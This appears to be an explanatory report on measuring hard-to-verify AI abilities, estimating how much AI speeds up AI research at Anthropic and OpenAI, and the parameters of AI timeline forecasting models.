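| Proposals per model | Raters | Marks in total | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | ±25 points |
| 80 | 1 | 160 | ±21 points |
| 20 | 4 | 160 | ±15 points |

Splitting the same 160 marks among four raters gives a much smaller margin of error than having one rater give them all. With a single rater, the margin can never fall below about 20 points, however many proposals the models write, because that rater's taste affects every mark. Even with four raters, a lead of 12 points could easily be noise, and the smaller margin assumes that the raters don't share the same taste.

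### Does judgement rise with everything else?

If judgement simply followed general ability, an index could leave it out and lose little information. LMCA offers some evidence that it does. Cooper and colleagues measured how often each model preferred the worse of two critiques, giving more weight to pairs that Cooper had rated far apart. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, GPT-3.5 had 0.158, and random guessing gave 0.173. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and the ranking was similar to those on other benchmarks.

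But reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each with one version that reasoned this way and one that did not. The reasoning version's error was lower in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small compared with the margins of error. They suspect that developers train reasoning mainly on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions. That would fit Burnham's "contingent" world, in which abilities rise together only because developers work on each of them.

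A weakness in the dataset affects both findings. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the dataset's makers are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument. The comparisons also include only models from 2025 and earlier, so they can't show whether more recent training carries over better.

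### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning from experience after its training has ended, and retains what it learns. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to replacing human workers with AI. New employees are often not very useful at first, and become valuable as they absorb corrections and learn how the organisation works. Patel compared working with current AI to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, where each student leaves after one mistake and the next has to play from written notes about what went wrong.

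One reply is that good notes may be enough for many office jobs. An AI can search thousands of pages of its own records in seconds, which no employee can do. Developers also release new models every few months and could train them on what earlier models learned at work. The disagreement is partly factual, since nobody knows how much of a job fits into notes, and partly about whether keeping notes counts as learning.

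The tests reflect this disagreement. Epoch AI tests whether a model can improve at a task through repeated attempts, typically by managing its context (the text it is working from) while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. On EBR-bench, its board-game test, models were not bad to begin with, but by August 2026 they had improved little, if at all, with repeated play.

LifelongAgentBench (2025) gives agents a sequence of database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks that share skills, so experience with earlier tasks should help with later ones. MemoryAgentBench (2025) gives a model information in pieces and checks, among other things, whether it can find a fact later and whether it notices when newer information contradicts it. A model with a good search tool for its notes might do well on MemoryAgentBench without ever getting better at a board game. Neither test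 requires a model's weights to change, so good results on them would not contradict an AGI score that gives GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, if that score was meant to measure something more permanent.

Learning is also harder to measure than skill, because it is a difference between two noisy scores. Suppose luck gives single-game scores a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's skill improves by 5 points between its first game and its tenth. Sixteen games are enough to estimate its starting skill to within 5 points. Estimating the gain to the same precision by comparing the first and tenth games takes 31 runs of ten games, or 310 games. Fitting a line through all ten scores in each run cuts the total to about 160 games.

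The result also matters for safety testing. Epoch AI points out that if a model can improve as it is used after release, tests before release no longer show the upper limit of what it can do. This applies to dangerous tasks as well as useful ones.

### The OECD's grades by expert judgement

The AI Capability Indicators, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025, include several such abilities. They cover nine human abilities, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the full human ability. Experts place the best AI systems on each scale by comparing the available evidence with a written description of each level.

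The OECD rated the creativity of late-2024 AI at level 3, which includes producing valuable work that differs markedly from the training data and combining ideas from different fields. It rated social interaction at level 2, and gave the same rating to the combined category of metacognition and critical thinking, which covers how well a system monitors what it knows and adjusts its approach.

The OECD acknowledges that good benchmarks are scarce for some of its scales and that it has to rely on expert judgement where they are missing. It presented the indicators as a beta version and asked researchers for comments.

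METR's staff mark particular pieces of work, so a second group could mark the same pieces and compare results. The OECD's experts grade the whole field against a paragraph of description, and the only way to test their reliability is to give another panel the same evidence and see whether it reaches the same level. A whole-number grade also doesn't show how close the decision was, so if half the experts favour 2 and half favour 3, either published grade will look as firm as a unanimous one. And because each level covers a wide range of ability, AI could improve for years without moving up a level.

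### Publish or withhold?

One argument for withholding scores like these is that people repeat the number and drop the margin of error. On LMCA, GPT-5's ranking error is 0.080 ± 0.016 and o3-pro's is 0.083 ± 0.018, but a league table would still rank one above the other. Another argument is that developers may train models to please the raters (Goodhart's law).

Even if evaluations leave judgement out, some forecasting models have a parameter for research taste, and a forecaster with no data has to guess its value. In the earlier example of the panel of scientists, ratings were worth including at a reduced weight even though their noise had half the variance of the skill itself. Publishing such ratings also exposes gaps that scores on verifiable tasks would hide. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that METR's move towards more creative evaluations was welcome,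 though much more work is needed.

Publishing results is easiest to justify when the differences are large. A finding that METR's staff would use none of the AI-designed evaluations is worth knowing even if the raters are somewhat inconsistent, as long as METR says how many designs they saw. EBR-bench's flat results are also useful as a baseline for later models. It is much harder to justify ranking two similar models or drawing a trend line through a few years of grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

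## How is the speed-up of AI research by AI measured?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, so each model may help produce the next one sooner. Measuring this speed-up is difficult because it depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic has nevertheless tied some of its safety commitments to a number for the speed-up, so a disagreement about the measurement is also about what the company has to do.

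### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

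- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest one it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

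A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which gives Anthropic further duties. If Anthropic then publishes a risk report with so much removed that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

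The policy doesn't name a scale for "aggregate capabilities". A footnote defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. But a company could also measure progress by points on a capability index or by the value of the research its models can do, and the rate of progress could double on one measure without doubling on the others.

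The two comparisons in the first condition can also give different results. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If the company has hired so many researchers that the index would have risen by 14 without AI, the pace is twice the old one but only about 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, so the condition is not met. Suppose instead that growth in computing power has slowed, so that progress without AI would have fallen to 5 points a year, and AI has brought it back to 10. AI has then doubled the pace, but the company is improving no faster than before. Anthropic changed the wording in July to make clear that the second case would not count, because the slowdown in other factors might keep offsetting the help from AI.

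The second condition depends on the words "plausible" and "substantially", which are not quantified. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, and its responsible scaling officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy. In its notes on the July version, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

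Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

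METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that Anthropic has never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of these models from the day it became available to most employees. The date matters for measuring a speed-up because a model can help with research inside the company long before its public release, or without ever being released.

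*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On these benchmarks, the company therefore progressed roughly twice as fast after October 2025 as before.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. With other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

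Difficulty has such a large effect because it determines how far apart the points on the index are. Later models score higher on the index than earlier ones, so if a point in that higher range represents 40% less improvement than a point lower down, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.1. The evidence is also weakest at the top of the index, because Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

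The estimate also depends on the date chosen for the break. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, the slope of Anthropic's index rose by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on which model marked the change. METR's own estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

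### Measurements and judgements

METR's main conclusion is broader than the result for the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range reflects the team's judgment after weighing different kinds of evidence, so it isn't a confidence interval.

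METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

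| Quantity | METR's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Fit to benchmark scores |
| The same, with other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Alternative fits |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 | Fit to benchmark scores |
| Current pace on well-specified tasks, relative to the earlier pace | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | Judgement, partly from redacted evidence |
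| AI's share of the current acceleration | About 80% | Guess, partly from redacted evidence |

The forecasting group AI Futures Project combined the first and last rows of this table to estimate how fast progress would be with AI's contribution alone. The overall pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. As 新智元 reports, the group pointed out that outsiders can see the curve behind the 1.9 but have to rely much more on METR for the 80%, and therefore for the 1.7.

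Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of what might be holding research back. Anthropic redacted this information because it could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose where a redaction affected its findings, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

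Publishing the redacted evidence in full would let outsiders check whether it supports a figure of 80% more strongly than one of 50%, which they can't do now. It might not settle the disagreement, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling of progress to the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

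Overall progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. In the footnote's example, a normal year brings a 3-fold gain in each. To reach an 81-fold gain while compute still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra gives a range of two to three times the normal rate for this step.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

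√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its old trend, tripling the rate takes 3², or nine, times as much effective labour, so the range of two to three becomes four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to keep adding labour to maintain the new pace. A researcher with an uplift of 10 would get ten days of work done each day, in meetings and reading as well as coding.

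Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the formula's result does depend heavily on its inputs. Tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 6 if labour counted for 60% and experiments for 40%, but about 16 if the weights were reversed. Counting only the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI would reduce the 9 in the example to about 6.

Speeding up engineers has a much smaller effect on overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. A company could therefore correctly report that its engineers had become much faster while its models were not improving much faster.

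### Trials, surveys and lines of code

Randomised trials measure uplift more directly. The experimenter randomly decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, then compares how long the two groups of tasks take. With enough tasks, differences in difficulty should cancel out.

METR ran such a trial with the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, though the developers believed it was making them faster, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). Those tools are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up, because these developers got even the direction wrong.

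Repeating the trial with better tools was harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers who declined to take part, or who withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. This biases the measured speed-up downwards. For example, if AI makes half of a developer's work four times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, work that used to take 100 hours takes about 54, a speed-up of 1.8. If the developer keeps the first half out of the trial, the measured speed-up is 1.2.

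Developers who run several agents at once create a second problem. Someone who supervises three agents may finish three tasks in the same hour. Timing the tasks separately would record an hour for each and miss the gain. METR concluded that its trial design no longer gave reliable estimates.

Staff surveys need no control group, because each person guesses how fast they would have worked without the AI. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was that it made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra observes that it matches the derived uplift of about 10 surprisingly well. But reasonable changes in the weights gave derived uplifts between 6 and 16, so an average poll answer of 7 or 15 would also have seemed to match.

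Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, based on an earlier survey of employees. Such answers are usable only if employees mean something specific by them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward interpretation: Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. The post's author thought it very unlikely that the models were that useful. An employee answering a quick poll may instead be thinking of the tasks that AI does well, or may count extra work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

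METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure activity rather than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the figure still implies an uplift of more than two if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some colleagues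 disagree.

A simple version of this argument treats coding as one-third of the input to research, in the same kind of formula that Cotra uses for labour and compute. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, because the cube root of eight is two. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

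### OpenAI's task-completion figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports a wider set of measurements, covering how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. It also includes a capability index for OpenAI's models.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

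A completion rate measures how often an agent succeeds, but the uplift depends on how much human time those successes save. If a researcher spends half their time on such tasks, and an agent finishes 46% of them without using any human time, the researcher saves 23% of the working week and becomes about 1.3 times as productive. At the March rate, the researcher would be about 1.13 times as productive. Time spent checking the agent's work would lower both numbers, while experiments that nobody would have tried by hand could raise them.

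The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more suitable tasks, and the rate will rise even if the agents are no better. They may also hand over harder tasks, which would hide real improvement. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but it would gradually stop resembling the work people do.

OpenAI did not present these figures as a measure of overall progress. In its September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because there are many other possible bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and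 judge which results to pursue.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests were no longer showing improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version of the report put the speed-up closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR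 agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In the document it filed before selling shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads the policy and METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Progress has been about twice as fast for a year, and AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

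Comparing current progress with past progress supports Cotra well if one accepts METR's baseline, but comparing it with expected progress supports Cotra less. If the index rises by 29 points a year instead of 15, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 14, the index would have risen by about 18 points without AI, so the current pace is only 1.6 times the expected one. With AI's share at 80%, the index would have to rise by 40 points a year to be twice as fast as expected. This calculation applies METR's guess about overall acceleration to the index and assumes that the contributions add up. The result is still well within the range that METR would not find surprising, so it gives reason to doubt that Anthropic has met the condition but doesn't prove that it hasn't.

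The baseline is also open to dispute. METR notes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Under the policy, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once kept up 18 points a year for three model generations, the present rate of 29 points a year would again be about 1.6 times as fast.

Sceptics also question the cause of the apparent acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether Anthropic was catching up with competitors or had a one-off rise in training compute. nostalgebraist suspects that the break in Anthropic's trend is only a later version of OpenAI's in 2024, when large-scale training for reasoning began. Nobody credits coding agents for the earlier break, because the agents of the time were too weak.

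In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. But the unreleased models continue the faster trend, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is good evidence against a single jump, though it is much weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024. METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains Anthropic's pace would bear directly on this question, but Anthropic redacted them.

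Faster improvement on well-specified tasks does not show that AI can do the rest of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and agents received those questions and thousands of dollars of credits to investigate them. The title states the conclusion, although two papers are a small sample. METR likewise found that Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

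Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though by how much was hard to state exactly. Under the policy, he must judge whether the speed-up is large enough.

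## Which hard-to-measure variables do timeline models include?

Timeline models use measurements of the present, such as a measured speed-up, to forecast when events like AI taking over AI research could happen. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has 33 parameters, or numbers that someone has to set before running the model. Several describe research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model of the same event that has eight parameters and leaves out research taste.

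### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its December model measures AI capability as effective compute, the amount of training compute a developer would need to build an equally good AI with present-day methods. If a company uses three times as much compute, and better methods make each operation five times as effective, its effective compute rises 15-fold.

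The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate the effective compute this requires by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length they think is enough. They then draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, which passes through today's estimated share and reaches 100% at that level of effective compute. As in Cotra's calculation, research also needs compute for experiments. Ten times as much coding labour counts as only about three times as much, because parallel workers are less efficient.

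The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. The third runs on to superintelligence. In all three stages,

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste, and these improvements raise research effort.

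### Giving research taste a value

There is no accepted test of research taste, so the forecasters define it as how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. They set the median researcher at an AI company to 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile to 3.7, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. A survey with 12 responses is loosely consistent with a constant multiplier among people. Applying the same multiplier to AI is a bolder assumption, because an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment, and Kwa had no idea whether that was realistic.

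The forecasters also needed to estimate how fast AI moves along this scale. As a guide, they used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on measurable skills. Eli Lifland's median estimate was 2.1 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, preferred 3. Taste would rise about 2.4-fold a year on Lifland's estimate and 3.8-fold on Kokotajlo's.

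This makes measured skills a proxy for taste, which works if the two improve together. It would work badly if taste is more like accumulated experience that goes out of date as a field changes. An AI would then need to keep seeing new experiments to maintain its taste, however much effective compute it had.

The speed matters because of the feedback loop. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is greater than β, improvements in taste can drive faster and faster progress even if coding and compute stand still. Ignoring physical limits, each doubling of research speed takes

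2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's medians in December were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last and taste alone could not sustain an explosion. But the spread of his guesses was wide enough that 38% of his simulations went the other way.

In August, Lifland raised his estimate of the speed from 2.1 to 2.3, and of the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. The AI Futures Project attributes the changes to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. If β stayed the same, they raise m to about 0.29, and each doubling takes only 7% longer than the last. With Kokotajlo's speed of 3, m is about 0.38, and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last.

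The P-Zero evaluation is the closest to a direct measurement here. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on verifiable tasks, but these results provide little evidence about choices that take years to prove right or wrong.

### A parameter that moves the date by two decades

Kwa objected mainly to the first stage, particularly its doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the previous one. At a value of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling is 10% easier than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. The forecasters favour values below 1 because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing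 this parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

It also interacts with another guess, the horizon that full coding automation requires. Kokotajlo's median was originally three years of human work and Lifland's was 125 years. To see the effect in a simplified calculation, suppose AI can do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

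| | Time to reach a 3-year horizon | Time to reach a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5.5 months | 69 months | 99 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 40 months | 47 months |

The very large disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast date by only seven months if doublings get easier, but by two and a half years if they don't. The full model spreads the dates further because growth in compute and staff slows in later years, so late doublings take even longer.

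More data on today's models won't easily determine the growth factor, because the curves that fit METR's results about equally well differ mainly at task lengths nobody has tested. The required horizon is even harder to determine, because it is unclear what a 125-year task would be or how much feedback a manager would give along the way. Kwa thought even a three-year horizon was far longer than automating coding required.

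### Eight parameters

Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(ln(C × S) − ln E))

S and β mean the same as before. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so if AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task has twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute add to research. In the second equation, σ is again the logistic function, C × S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The automation velocity, v, sets how quickly further improvement increases automation.

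A one-year example with values inside Kwa's ranges shows how the equations work. It assumes that AI does 40% of tasks in January 2026 and that v is 0.4, α is 0.225, ζ is 0.675 and β is 0.6. Over the year, software efficiency rises 5-fold and compute rises 2.6-fold, so effective compute rises 13-fold.

When f is 40%, its log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), are −0.41. Over the year, they rise by 0.4 × ln 13, or 1.03, to 0.62, which corresponds to an f of 65%.

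The number of people doubles, and automation concentrates them on fewer tasks, so labour per remaining task is 3.4 times as large. Raised to the power 0.225, this multiplies research by 1.32. The extra compute multiplies it by 1.91, for a total of 2.5. But software efficiency has risen 5-fold, which, with β at 0.6, makes further gains 2.6 times as hard to get. Software therefore improves 4.7-fold a year, slightly slower than the old rate of 5-fold. If f had stayed at 40%, the rate would have fallen to 3.9-fold.

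Kwa ran many simulations, drawing values from ranges that were educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Most runs gave 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, despite three deliberately conservative assumptions: the horizon never grows faster than exponentially, AI never automates every task, and progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year.

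The date depends mostly on β and v. In the example, f has to rise from 40% to 99%, which takes a 270,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 4.9 years at 13-fold growth a year. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which gives a range of 2.9 to 8.2 years for the same increase.

Kwa removed the time horizon but kept the uncertainty it was supposed to resolve about how much AI must improve before it can do the rest of the work. That uncertainty enters the AI Futures Model through the required horizon and the growth factor, and Kwa's model through v. The meaning of v is clearer, since it could be estimated by measuring automation at two times.

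### Is uplift any easier to measure?

Kwa argued that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of likely dates much more than time horizons do. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f). Lifland doubted that uplift would help that much. He thought it might do about as well as time horizons, or slightly better, but there was very little evidence on its current value or the shape of its trend.

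Kwa's example shows how much a small error matters. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% at the start of 2026. The log-odds rose by about 0.88, and at that rate the share would reach 95% in another four years. But if the 2025 figure was really 30%, the log-odds rose by only 0.34, and reaching 95% would take ten years. Shares of 20% and 30% correspond to uplifts of 1.25 and 1.43. Nobody could have told those uplifts apart, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

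Lifland was right about the evidence available in February. Kwa expected better data within months, and the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better input by the end of 2026. Lifland also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa accepted that a considered view should be less certain than the simulation results.

### April: new tasks and a lower bar

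The AI Futures Project changed its own inputs three times during 2026. Its two longest-serving forecasters gave these median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Indicators | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Time horizon | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Time horizon, new version | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Uplift, revenue and time horizon | November 2027 | January 2030 |

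Rebuilding the model had already moved the date more than any of these revisions did. With Lifland's median settings, the version behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027, while the December model predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from reducing the effect of early automation, partly because the older version had omitted diminishing returns and contained a bug. Adding experiment compute accounted for about another year. The forecasters said that such changes had moved their views more than new evidence had.

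In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list several reasons why the April forecasts gave earlier dates. They had switched to METR's new version of the time horizon and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

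With constant doubling times and a starting horizon of one hour, the simplified calculation gives 69 months for Kokotajlo's old values and 44 for his new ones. By this rough estimate, the lower requirement accounts for between a quarter and a third of the difference, depending on which change is applied first, and the faster doubling accounts for the rest.

The new tasks alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, so they could account for most of that faster doubling. If so, about half of Kokotajlo's revision came from a new version of the indicator, and perhaps a fifth from new models and further analysis.

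That doesn't make the revision a mistake. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new version, notes that METR's original report had already suggested a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six data points. Epoch AI later found faster progress on its own index and on a set of maths benchmarks. The new tasks probably gave a clearer view of a speed-up that had happened more than a year earlier. The lower requirement is harder to defend on the evidence, because a strong new model doesn't show how long a horizon full automation needs.

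### August: uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters had largely accepted Kwa's criticism of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full coding automation. They now give most weight to coding uplift and also use the leading AI company's revenue.

Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives:

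| Value changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required level now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds under four months, whereas requiring a 125-year horizon instead of a 3-year one could add 30 months. But current uplift is harder to estimate than a current horizon. The values of 1.2 and 4 both come from real data. METR's later trial, which was biased downward, found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4.

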